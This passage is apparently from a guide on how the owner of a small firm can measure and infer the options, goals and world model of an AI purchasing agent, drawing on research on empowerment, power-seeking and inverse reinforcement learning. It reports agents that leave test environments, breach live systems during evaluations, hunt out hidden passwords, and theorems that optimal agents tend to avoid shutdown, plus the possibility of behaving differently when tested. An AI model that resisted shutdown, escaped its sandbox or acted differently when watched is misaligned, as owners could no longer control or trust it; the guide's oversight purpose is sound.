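The figure is lower when the results of the agent's actions depend partly on chance. For example, an agent might choose only between express delivery, which arrives on Monday nine times in ten and otherwise on Thursday, and standard delivery, which has the reverse odds. If each service always arrived on its more likely day, the figure would be 1 bit. With these odds it is about 0.53 bits, and if both services were equally likely to arrive on either day, it would be zero. A standard procedure for larger problems is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with all actions equally likely, shifts weight towards those whose results differ most from the average, and repeats until the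 value settles.

An owner who uses this measure has to decide which outcomes to distinguish. Klyubin and colleagues counted only what the agent can sense. On their definition, a person has no control over a single neuron, even if a surgeon could see it fire, because the person never perceives the result. Likewise, the definition would not count a supplier's annoyance if the purchasing agent that caused it could not sense it. The owner will usually care more about effects on the firm, whether or not the agent can detect them, and should define the outcomes to include those effects.

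The number of bits is also a poor guide to possible harm. If the agent became able to close the firm's bank account, that ninth outcome would raise its empowerment from 3 bits to about 3.2. If it could instead set the delivery time to any of 1,024 minutes, this alone would give it 10 bits, with little effect on the workshop. An inventory therefore needs to record separately how much damage each outcome could do and whether anyone could undo it. Part of that damage depends on who relies on the agent, which a list of its tools doesn't show.

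### Measuring empowerment from logs

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that researchers often confuse. Potential empowerment is the influence an agent could have from its present state if it used its options as fully as possible. Effective empowerment is the influence it has under its actual policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. In their example, a hiker at the top of a mountain with many trails leading down has high potential empowerment, but must actually walk down different trails to have effective empowerment.

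The inventory concerns the agent's potential empowerment, while the log of its choices is evidence about its effective empowerment. Suppose that whenever the workshop needs a seal, the purchasing agent orders from B by standard delivery 80% of the time and from A by standard delivery otherwise. Its effective empowerment is then about 0.72 bits, compared with a potential empowerment of 3 bits. If it always ordered from B by standard delivery, its effective empowerment would be zero, though it could still take any of the eight actions.

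*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents EELMA, a method for estimating effective empowerment from an agent's text logs. EELMA turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that differently worded descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. It then learns to score how well a later observation fits the current one, once with knowledge of the action and once without. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action influenced what came later.

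They first tested this on small games where they could calculate the true value. On a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, ranking situations by the estimates gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the true values (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Rewording the observations hardly changed the estimates, but it badly distorted those from the older approach of counting how often each text occurs.

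Song and colleagues tested whether agents with more empowerment also perform better on realistic tasks, and the results were mixed. Empowerment correlated strongly with performance on three of four groups of web-browsing tasks (0.83 to 0.94). It did not correlate with performance on shopping tasks, perhaps because success there depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. On customer-service tasks for an airline, the largest of three models had both the most empowerment and the best results, but for a retailer the order was reversed. All three models failed nearly every task, and the smaller ones invented many invalid tool calls, whose varied error messages the method counted as influence over the world.

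Ji and colleagues give a mathematical reason not to expect a perfect match. They prove that, in a world with finitely many states and for goals that treat all states alike, empowerment sets a minimum on how well an agent can adapt to a new goal. But a higher minimum does not guarantee a better result. In one of their examples, an agent that can reliably reach two places has more empowerment than one that can reach three less reliably, yet the second agent does better on average over random goals.

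In the web tests, the model Qwen's score on forum tasks was misleadingly high given its poor performance. In 40% of its runs, it had left the test copy of the forum and gone to real websites. An owner would want to know that an agent had gone somewhere it shouldn't, even though this is noise to someone measuring ability.

Song and colleagues also removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a short memory of its previous step, managed this in 137 of 182 runs. The estimate averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 when it typed invalid ones. (True mutual information cannot be negative, so the minus sign is an error of the approximation.) The method picked out a moment at which the agent gained many options, without being set up to look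 for logins. But these averages cover only the typing, so an owner can't tell from them whether the estimate would also have risen when the agent merely found the password.

EELMA could therefore alert the owner when an agent has just begun to use an option, but it doesn't help with options the agent does not use. It also needs varied data. The game experiments used hundreds of runs with random starting points and goals, whereas the purchasing agent's 200 monthly orders are mostly alike.

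### Why many goals favour having more options

If an agent keeps acquiring new options, an owner may suspect that it has a goal of its own. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a result that bears on this. They worked with Markov decision processes, which are models with a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to every state and stands for a goal. Their definition of power is the ability to achieve a range of goals:

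POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward in the present state s. V*(s, γ) is the greatest total reward obtainable from s when each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1. The average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

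In a simple case, γ is close to 1, rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent can stay permanently in any one of k outcomes. It will pick the outcome with the highest reward, which averages k/(k + 1). Its power is therefore 0.5 with one possible outcome, 0.89 with eight and 0.97 with 32. The calendar adds little to the purchasing agent's power, although it raised the agent's empowerment from 3 bits to 5.

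The main theorem, by Turner and colleagues, shows that in certain environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose that an agent can never leave shutdown, but by staying on it could settle in any of eight other states. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of the eight gives a reward function that makes staying on best. If all nine rewards differ, shutdown gets the highest in only one in nine of the possible arrangements. The theorem generalises this to environments where one set of options contains a copy of another. In such environments, agents that maximise their average reward over the long run also tend to avoid shutdown.

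The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can observe all of them, and that it acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained agents are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes the optimality assumption with a theorem that extends the power-seeking result to nearly optimal behaviour. An agent built on a language model may not be close to optimal for any simple reward function, so it is unclear how far the theorem applies to such agents.

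A more serious practical objection is that when the theorem refers to "most" rearrangements of rewards, it counts them all equally. A goal that rewards the purchasing agent for late deliveries counts as much as the goal the firm assigned. Developers don't pick goals at random, and Turner and colleagues concede that some rearrangements may be much more likely than others. The share of possible goals that favor resisting shutdown is therefore not the probability that a given agent will resist it.

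The best action also does not always lead to more power. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the alternative leads to one with 2/3, yet the first action has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal because gaining power there is a detour. They also say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power would take it away from others.

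For an owner, the result weakens the inference from new options to a hidden goal. If an option helps with most goals, agents with very different goals will all want it. Suppose the purchasing agent asks for access to the workshop's calendar. An agent with the assigned goal might do this with probability 0.8, and one that secretly favours supplier B with probability 0.9. An owner who had put the chance of secret favouritism at 5% should then raise it to

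(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 5.6%.

The owner can infer almost nothing about the agent's goal from its request for calendar access. The owner should decide whether to grant it based on what the agent could do with the calendar, which the inventory should list.

### When the agent can reach more than the owner thinks

Even the companies that build the most capable models have misjudged what those models could reach. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one) had breached three real organisations during tests of their cybersecurity skills. Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations, which let the models reach live systems. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The evaluations dated back to April and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, so it took at most about four months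 to discover them.

OpenAI had a similar delay. In June 2026 its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people, but OpenAI did not learn of this until August. It is understandable for an inventory of what agents can do to miss an option that nobody has used. Here the agents had already used the option, so even a list of their past actions would have revealed the access, if the list was complete and someone had read it.

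Anthropic's case shows the weakness of a list made from settings, which is that settings describe only the configuration someone intended. At the invented firm, the vendor might mistakenly connect a practice version of the ordering tool to C's live system. The settings page would label the tool "test", the owner's inventory would list no real orders under that heading, and the owner would first notice a problem when a crate of seals was delivered. Trying to reach the live system from inside the test before the agent started work would have revealed the mistake in minutes.

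An owner can also estimate in advance how much noticing a problem late could cost. At 200 orders a month of up to $2,000 each, unwanted purchases that go unnoticed for two months could cost the firm as much as $800,000.

### Which changes an owner can see

A changed permission is the easiest change to see, if the owner makes it or the vendor announces it. The owner can save a copy of the settings every week and compare it with the last one. Additions by the vendor or a supplier may not appear in the settings, as with the currency converter.

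A simple alarm can list every combination of tool and destination in the agent's log and alert the owner when a new one appears. The owner can predict how often this will happen with the Good-Turing estimate. It puts the chance that the next entry will be new at roughly the number of combinations seen exactly once, divided by the total number of entries. If a year's 2,400 orders include 12 combinations that occurred only once, the chance is 12/2,400 = 0.5% per order, or about one alert a month. A sudden rise well above that rate deserves attention even if each new use looks harmless.

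A gain in skill leaves no such trace. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent in an environment with five possible end states, two of which are very hard to find. With the same evenly spread rewards as before, the agent's power is 1/2 while it knows nothing and acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach three of the end states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. The environment and the permitted actions stay the same throughout. The purchasing agent's power could grow in the same way if the vendor installed a better model that can complete B's nine-page form for changing a delivery address, which the old model always abandoned on page four. The owner would find out only by testing the agent on tasks it used to fail, or when an order went to the wrong address.

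An option that the agent has discovered but not used is harder still to detect. If the agent opens an old file containing the bookkeeper's bank login while looking for a parts list, the log will contain one more read of the shared folder among hundreds. The owner could search the agent's memory for the login, if the vendor allows that. It is safer to assume that the agent has found everything it could have read, and to change the password.

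## Working out the agent's goals from its choices

An owner can try to infer an agent's goal from its answers to questions, the reasoning it writes before it acts, or its choices. Answers and written reasoning give quick results, but an agent can say one thing and do another. Choices are harder to interpret because the same choice can serve many goals.

### Asking the agent and reading its reasoning

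If the owner of the invented pump repair firm asks the purchasing agent what its goal is, the agent will probably say it is to keep the workshop supplied at the lowest cost. The firm's instructions are part of the text the model receives, so an agent that secretly favoured supplier A could repeat them as easily as one that followed them, and the reply doesn't help the owner tell the two apart. Questioning also had limited success in the hidden-objective audits. A question about a single order is more useful because the owner can check the answer against the log.

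An agent may describe a good plan in its written reasoning and then not follow it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only with random errors. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but took no more. It chose a worse arrangement than it could have found. Across the experiment, the models nearly always described a sensible approach, but most did not carry it out as well as they could.

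A choice can also depend on something the agent's reasoning leaves out, as happened with some of the models with planted biases about race, gender and age. The purchasing agent may therefore favour A even if its reasoning never mentions a preference.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function and a system learns the behaviour that earns the highest total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for reward functions that would make it the best choice. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out in a form that an observer can follow step by step:

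1. Describe the environment, meaning the possible states, the actions, the chance that each action leads to each state, and how much less the agent values a reward that comes later.
2. Record the agent's policy, which is the action it takes in each state.
3. For every action it did not take, write down an inequality: taking that action once and then returning to the policy must not earn more than following the policy throughout.
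4. Keep every reward function that satisfies all the inequalities.

In matrix form, the inequalities are

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward in each state. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of the next state under the agent's policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is again the weight on a reward one step later. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards, so the left-hand side is what the agent gains by following its policy for one step instead of taking action a.

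Suppose that the purchasing agent has sent every order for bearings to A. On a typical order, A charges $300 and delivers in three days, B charges $320 and takes five, and C charges $330 and takes four. To keep the example simple, treat each order as a single decision with no later effects, and assume that the agent's reward is the sum of p for each dollar saved, d for each day saved, and a bonus b for buying from A. Since it preferred A to B and to C,

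20p + 2d + b ≥ 0 and 30p + d + b ≥ 0.

An agent that cares only about price (p = 1, d = 0, b = 0) satisfies both inequalities. So does one that cares only about speed, and one that simply favours A. Even an agent that prefers to pay more satisfies them if it cares enough about speed (p = −1, d = 30, b = 0).

An algorithm must use a further rule to select one of the solutions. Ng and Russell's rule selects the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards in many states. Amin and Singh describe such rules as heuristics. The chosen function may explain the agent's behaviour neatly, but that behaviour supports the rejected functions equally well.

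More orders of the same kind wouldn't help the owner tell these goals apart. Suppose the owner gives "cheapest" and "fastest" a probability of 45% each and "favour A" 10%. The owner also assumes that the agent follows its goal 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two suppliers at random. An ordinary order then has a 90% chance of going to A under all three goals, so after 2,000 such orders the probabilities are still 45%, 45% and 10%.

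### Which ambiguities new situations can remove

Amin and Singh separate two causes of this ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from the way numbers stand for preferences. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the agent's best choices unchanged in every possible environment. A reward function that gives every state the same score also fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Observing choices cannot remove this ambiguity, but most of it is harmless. Scoring four outcomes as 1, 2, 3 and 4 rather than 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 makes no practical difference.

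Experimental ambiguity arises when the candidate goals would lead to the same choices in the situations the agent has faced. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. The agent may want only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls shows that it does value y. In another maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, which lets the observer compare the two rewards.

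An experimenter who could decide where every action leads would provably need few experiments to work out the agent's goals. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the state the agent values most, then finds the one it values least in the same way. Next, the experimenter offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent has no clear preference. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 64 states and a precision of 1%, about 19 would be enough: six to find the best state, six to find the worst and seven to narrow down the odds.

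Real experimenters have less control. In a simulation on a grid of 100 squares, Amin and Singh could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even the best of many methods that used a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. They recovered the rewards effectively by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

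### Test orders for the purchasing agent

The owner of the invented firm can do something similar by changing the quotes. The owner switches ordering off and presents written cases, as when checking for a change of model.

| Case | A | B | C | "Cheapest" picks | "Fastest" picks | "Favour A" picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | $300, 3 days | $320, 5 days | $330, 4 days | A | A | A |
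| A loses on price | $320, 3 days | $300, 5 days | $330, 4 days | B | A | A |
| A loses on speed | $300, 5 days | $320, 3 days | $330, 4 days | A | B | A |
| A loses on both | $320, 5 days | $300, 4 days | $330, 3 days | B | C | A |

The last case separates all three goals. If the agent picks A, the probability of "favour A" rises from 10% to about 67%, on the same assumptions as before. If it picks A again in a second case of this design with different prices, the probability rises to about 97%. The owner should change the details between cases, because an agent that misread a quote once may misread it the same way every time.

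An agent may also weigh price, speed and supplier together, and then the owner has to measure how much each counts. In one series of cases, A is out of stock and C delivers a day faster than B. The owner varies C's price to find how much extra the agent will pay to save a day. In another series, A and B deliver on the same day, and the owner varies A's price to find how much extra the agent will pay for A. If the amount is between $0 and $64 and the agent chooses consistently, the owner can find it to within a dollar in six well-chosen cases, because each one halves the remaining range. Suppose the agent will pay up to $12 extra to save a day and up to $30 extra to buy from A. With 40 bearing orders a month, its preference for A could cost the firm as much as $1,200 a month.

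The owner also needs to vary the order of the quotes. If A's quote always comes first, an agent that tends to take the first item on a list will look the same as one that favours A. The owner should also run the cases with the agent's memory in place and again with it erased. A preference that disappears when the memory is erased probably comes from an old note.

These tests will leave some ambiguities. The agent may pay $30 more for A because it expects A's bearings to last longer, which could be a sensible way to pursue the assigned goal. The owner could test that explanation with cases in which all three suppliers have the same warranty and failure rate. If the owner tested only small orders of bearings, the preference may not extend to larger orders or other products. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test than it would when placing a real order.

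### Separating rewards now from rewards later

Suppose seller A pays a rebate to customers who place 30 orders in a quarter. The agent may choose A because A's offer is the best today, or because the order brings the rebate closer. The agent's choices depend only on the sum of these two benefits.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much this hides. They considered agents that choose partly at random, taking better actions more often but never giving up an action completely. Such an agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. It takes action a in situation s with probability

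π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

Q(s, a) is the total value of the action, including its later effects, and V(s) is the value of being in the situation. For example, if the agent picks A nine times as often as B, A's total value must exceed B's by λ × ln 9, or about 2.2λ.

The observer may then assign any value v(s) to each situation, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed choices:

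f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the average v of the next situation).

This freedom exists because there are more unknown rewards than independent choice rates. With four levels of stock and three suppliers, there are 12 rewards to find. The three choice rates at each level of stock must add up to one, so only eight of the 12 rates are independent. That leaves four unknowns, the four values of v.

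Cao and colleagues prove that a second set of observations can identify the agent's rewards if those rewards stay the same but the agent discounts the future at a different rate, or its actions have sufficiently different consequences. In the example, the two sets together give 12 equations, one for each combination of stock level and supplier, with eight unknown values. If the equations differ enough, they determine the rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. For the invented firm, the second set could come from a quarter in which supplier A suspended its rebate. If the agent then went back to comparing prices, it had probably wanted the rebate.

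Amin and Singh's agents always choose the best action, so an observer can't learn the scale of the rewards from their choices. Here the agent chooses partly at random and makes fewer bad choices when more is at stake, so the observer can infer the scale from how often it chooses badly. But the observer has to know λ and the discount rates, and must estimate accurately how often the agent takes each action. When the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in those estimates can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

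### The same choices with the opposite goal

All these inferences assume that the agent tends to choose what its goal favours. Without that assumption, even unlimited testing cannot identify the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the rewards into actions. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but the proof applies to any fixed policy. An agent that always buys from A could be any of the following:

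| Agent | Reward for buying from A | Reward for any other purchase | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants A | 1 | 0 | The action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, wants to avoid A | −1 | 0 | The action with the lowest reward |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | A, whatever the rewards |

The same construction works for more complicated behaviour. In every situation, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Reversing the signs or setting all the rewards to zero gives the other explanations. New test orders can't rule out any of these explanations, because the observer can extend each one to cover the results.

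Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its rewards. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to that length, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one. The three explanations in the table are also close to the shortest possible, because any explanation that reproduces the behaviour must contain the policy, and these three add only a few instructions to it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of an agent's biases would be longer. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. The observer cannot get these beliefs from the agent's behaviour, however much of it they see.

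An owner who only wants to predict orders can ignore the difference, because all three explanations lead to the same predictions. An owner who wants to correct the agent, however, needs to tell explanations apart in more realistic cases. Suppose the agent pays A $320 when B has offered $300. It may favour A, or it may want the lowest price but wrongly think that B's quote excludes tax. Clearer quotes would correct the mistake but wouldn't change the preference. The owner could ask the agent to rank the same quotes by price. If it ranks them correctly, the owner can reasonably conclude that it knew B was cheaper, though this assumes that the agent reads quotes the same way when it orders. The owner can rule out the anti-rational agent with a similar working assumption, that companies don't sell agents that reliably do the opposite of what the agents aim for.

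### Choosing among a few candidate goals

An owner usually suspects only a few goals, and comparing those is easier than searching through every possible reward function. Researchers call this comparison goal recognition. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) defines a goal recognition problem as a planning task (the starting situation and the available actions), a set of possible goals, and a sequence of observations.

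In 2009 and 2010, Ramírez and Geffner showed how to solve it with ordinary planning software. As *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) explains, their method finds two plans for each candidate goal, the cheapest that fits the observations and the cheapest that does not. If Δ is the cost of the first minus the cost of the second, the chance of the observations under that goal is

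P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

A goal becomes more likely the more efficiently the observed actions lead to it. This approach assumes that agents tend to choose more efficient plans, according to *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020). The number β is how efficient the observer thinks the agent is. Bayes' rule then combines how well the actions fit each goal with how plausible that goal was beforehand.

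Suppose the purchasing agent has one bearing to buy and downloads C's entire price list. Buying the bearing takes five tool calls with the download and three without, so Δ, measured in tool calls, is 2. The owner also wonders whether the agent is surveying all of C's prices, which nobody asked it to do. That would take four calls with the download and 12 without, so Δ = −8. With β = 1, the chance of the download is about 12% if the agent is only buying a bearing and nearly 100% if it is surveying prices. If the owner initially gave the survey a probability of 5%, the download raises it to about 31%. With β = 0.5, which allows for a less efficient agent, the probability rises only to about 16%, because a less efficient agent's detours are weaker evidence of a hidden purpose.

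The method has to solve 40 planning problems for 20 candidate goals, and each problem can be very hard. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an approach that takes less computation, in which a language model reads the observations and rates how well each goal fits them. The amount of computation then depends mainly on the length of the text. The paper argues that language models should be better at this than at planning, because they only have to interpret actions rather than invent them. A small firm could easily try this approach on its logs. But a model that relies on general knowledge may miss an unusual goal, and neither method can find a goal that is missing from the list.

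*Active Goal Recognition* (2019) points out that most methods also assume the observer only watches. It proposes combining goal recognition with planning, so that the observer can act to get more informative observations. The test orders for bearings are a simple example.

### Measuring pursuit and ability

Once the owner has a candidate goal, the next step is to measure how strongly the agent pursues it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this by calculating how much better one can predict the agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random. The measure allows for imperfect agents by considering every level of competence, from random to optimal, and using the one that predicts the decisions best.

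In their example, a mouse can go left or right and finds cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19,

while one that always finds the cheese scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could carry a minus sign in such cases.

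Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent was pursuing it. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid, even an optimal agent's score for reaching it fell, because more ways of behaving would now succeed. The score also depends on which goal the observer chooses to measure. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. The purchasing agent that always buys bearings from A would get the maximum score for three suppliers, ln 3 ≈ 1.10, for "cheapest", "fastest" and "favour A" alike, so the owner would still need test orders to tell these goals apart. The owner also can't calculate the score from a log alone, because the calculation requires trying out other policies in the same environment.

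A low score can mean that the agent isn't trying or that it tries and fails. Everitt and colleagues criticise earlier measures, including this one, for not separating the two. Their own measure compares the agent's results with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the agent does all it can, even if the result is poor, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. To estimate what an agent could achieve, researchers test it on each part of a task separately, then simulate how well it would do on the full task if it performed every part as well as it did in those tests.

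Suppose the invented firm would pay an average of $330 for a part if it picked suppliers at random, and the purchasing agent pays $318. The owner tests the agent separately on collecting quotes and on finding the cheapest in a complete set, and the results suggest it could get the average down to $310. Its score is (330 − 318) / (330 − 310) = 0.6. If the tests had suggested it could only reach $318, its score would be 1, and the owner should look for a more capable model rather than a hidden motive.

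Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks at a time. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. When estimating a block's height was the whole task, most models did it reasonably well, but every one took significantly fewer measurements when it was only the first step of a larger task. As a result, most performed below their ability. Longer text in the model's context did not explain the drop. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

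These models are now old, and the experiment left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies. The method also works best for tasks that divide neatly into parts. Most importantly, it measures only how far an agent pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measurement. A score of 0.6 at the invented firm could mean that the agent stops after two quotes to save time, or that it favours A. The owner could find out which by checking the log to see whether the agent had requested the cheaper quote.

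### A useless key in a grid world

An agent may also respond to something that merely looks like a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a model with public weights. The model saw a full text map of a grid and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its accuracy, so the model did not seem to depend on accidental features of the map.

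They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that did not follow a shortest path to the goal, 75% went towards the key. This figure needs care because only about 3% of all moves were off a shortest path, and in an open grid roughly half of all possible moves bring the agent nearer to any given square. In another set of grids, the model could choose between two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%).

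Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, an owner could see an agent consistently favour something that nobody assigned and that serves no further plan. The purchasing agent might similarly prefer offers labelled "discount" even when they cost more.

To find out why the model made mistakes, they also trained probes, small programs that predict one thing from a model's internal activity. The probes were used to work out how the model represented the contents of each square. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It located the model and the goal only approximately, on average placing each within two squares of its true position.

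Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves by a model with an inaccurate map, and nobody could have discovered this from the moves alone. The share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded map ranged from 88.4% on grids with few walls to 37.4% on the most maze-like, so inaccurate maps explain fewer of the errors where the task is hardest.

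The evidence that the model used such a map is weaker. Its moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, perhaps because the probes had to output a single position even where the model's own information was vague. The model's choices changed only when the researchers altered its internal activity in all layers at once. Arghal and colleagues accept that they have not established a causal link.

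The owner of a rented agent can't probe its internal activity, but can compare each order with the information the agent had at the time. If the purchasing agent pays supplier A $320 when supplier C charges $290, the log may show that C's last quote to the agent was $340. If so, A was the cheaper choice based on the agent's information, and the owner should fix the outdated quote before suspecting that the agent prefers A.

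## Predicting what the agent will do in situations not yet seen

An agent's choice depends on its goal and its world model, which is what it expects each action to lead to. An owner who knows both can often work out what the agent would choose in a situation that has never come up.

Suppose the firm's purchasing agent estimates a 95% chance that supplier A will deliver a seal on time and an 80% chance that supplier B will. A charges $15 more. If the owner tells the agent that a late seal costs the workshop $200, buying from A saves an expected 0.15 × $200 = $30, so the agent should buy from A. If a late seal cost only $50, the expected saving would be $7.50, and the agent should buy from B. The owner can predict both choices without running either case, but first has to find out the agent's two estimates.

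### Extracting a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have a world model, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone. The observer sets the goal and uses the choices to find the world model, unlike in inverse reinforcement learning.

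The method gives the agent a goal that it can reach in two ways, and its first action shows which way it thinks is likelier to succeed. To learn what the purchasing agent expects of B, the owner could switch ordering off and set this goal:

- either place the first order with A, and then have B deliver on time at most k times in 25 orders;
- or place the first order with C, and then have B deliver on time more than k times in 25 orders.

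When k is small, the second way is more likely to succeed, so the agent should start with C. As the owner raises k, the agent eventually switches to A. If it first switches at k = 20, its choices imply that B is on time in about 20/25 = 80% of cases. The owner needs to see only the first order each time, and can find the switching point in five questions by halving the range with each one.

The estimate differs from the true probability P by at most

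√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

n is the number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and d is its failure rate. A failure rate of 0.2 means that, on every goal of that length, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent. Each of B's orders counts as two sub-goals (placing it and getting the right result), and the first order adds one more, so 25 orders require n = 51. With P = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11 at n = 51 and 0.06 at n = 201 (100 orders).

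Whether this is accurate enough depends on the prediction. With 25 orders, the error could be about 0.09 for B and 0.05 for A, so A's advantage could be anywhere from 1 to 29 percentage points. If a late seal costs $200, that advantage is worth between $2 and $58, and the owner can't tell whether the agent would pay $15 for it. With 100 orders, the range narrows to $16–$44. All of it is above $15, so the owner can predict that the agent will buy from A.

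An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. With d = 0.9, the maximum error is the same 0.06 when n reaches 1,601. The error can be larger relative to the probability when an event is rare. With P = 0.01, n = 51 and d = 0.2, it can be 0.022, more than twice the probability. An agent can therefore perform well while ignoring an event that happens once in a hundred orders, and the owner may care most about such events.

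### What the proof assumes

The proof requires an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent must see the whole state and not choose at random. It doesn't matter how developers built or trained the agent, or whether it plans. The purchasing agent's world fits these conditions only roughly. B's punctuality varies with the season, a bankrupt supplier doesn't come back, and the agent can't see into anyone's warehouse.

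If the conditions hold, the method recovers the real probabilities, because a competent agent must have got them roughly right. But to predict a particular agent, the owner wants to know what it expects, even where it is mistaken. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's expectations if the observer assumes instead that the agent acts almost as well as possible given its own model of the world. The owner can then check those expectations against the real figures. If the agent's choices imply that B is on time 80% of the time but the ledger shows 60%, the agent probably has outdated information.

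They tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents because each failed completely on some goals, but the procedure still worked well because their average failure rate was low. Goals deeper than 100 hardly improved the estimates, presumably because deeper goals measure an agent's expectations more precisely but can't correct errors in them.

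These agents planned with an explicit model, although the procedure had no access to it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on a language model. A language model may also misjudge the odds of 20 successes in 25, and the owner would then mistake an arithmetic error for a belief about B.

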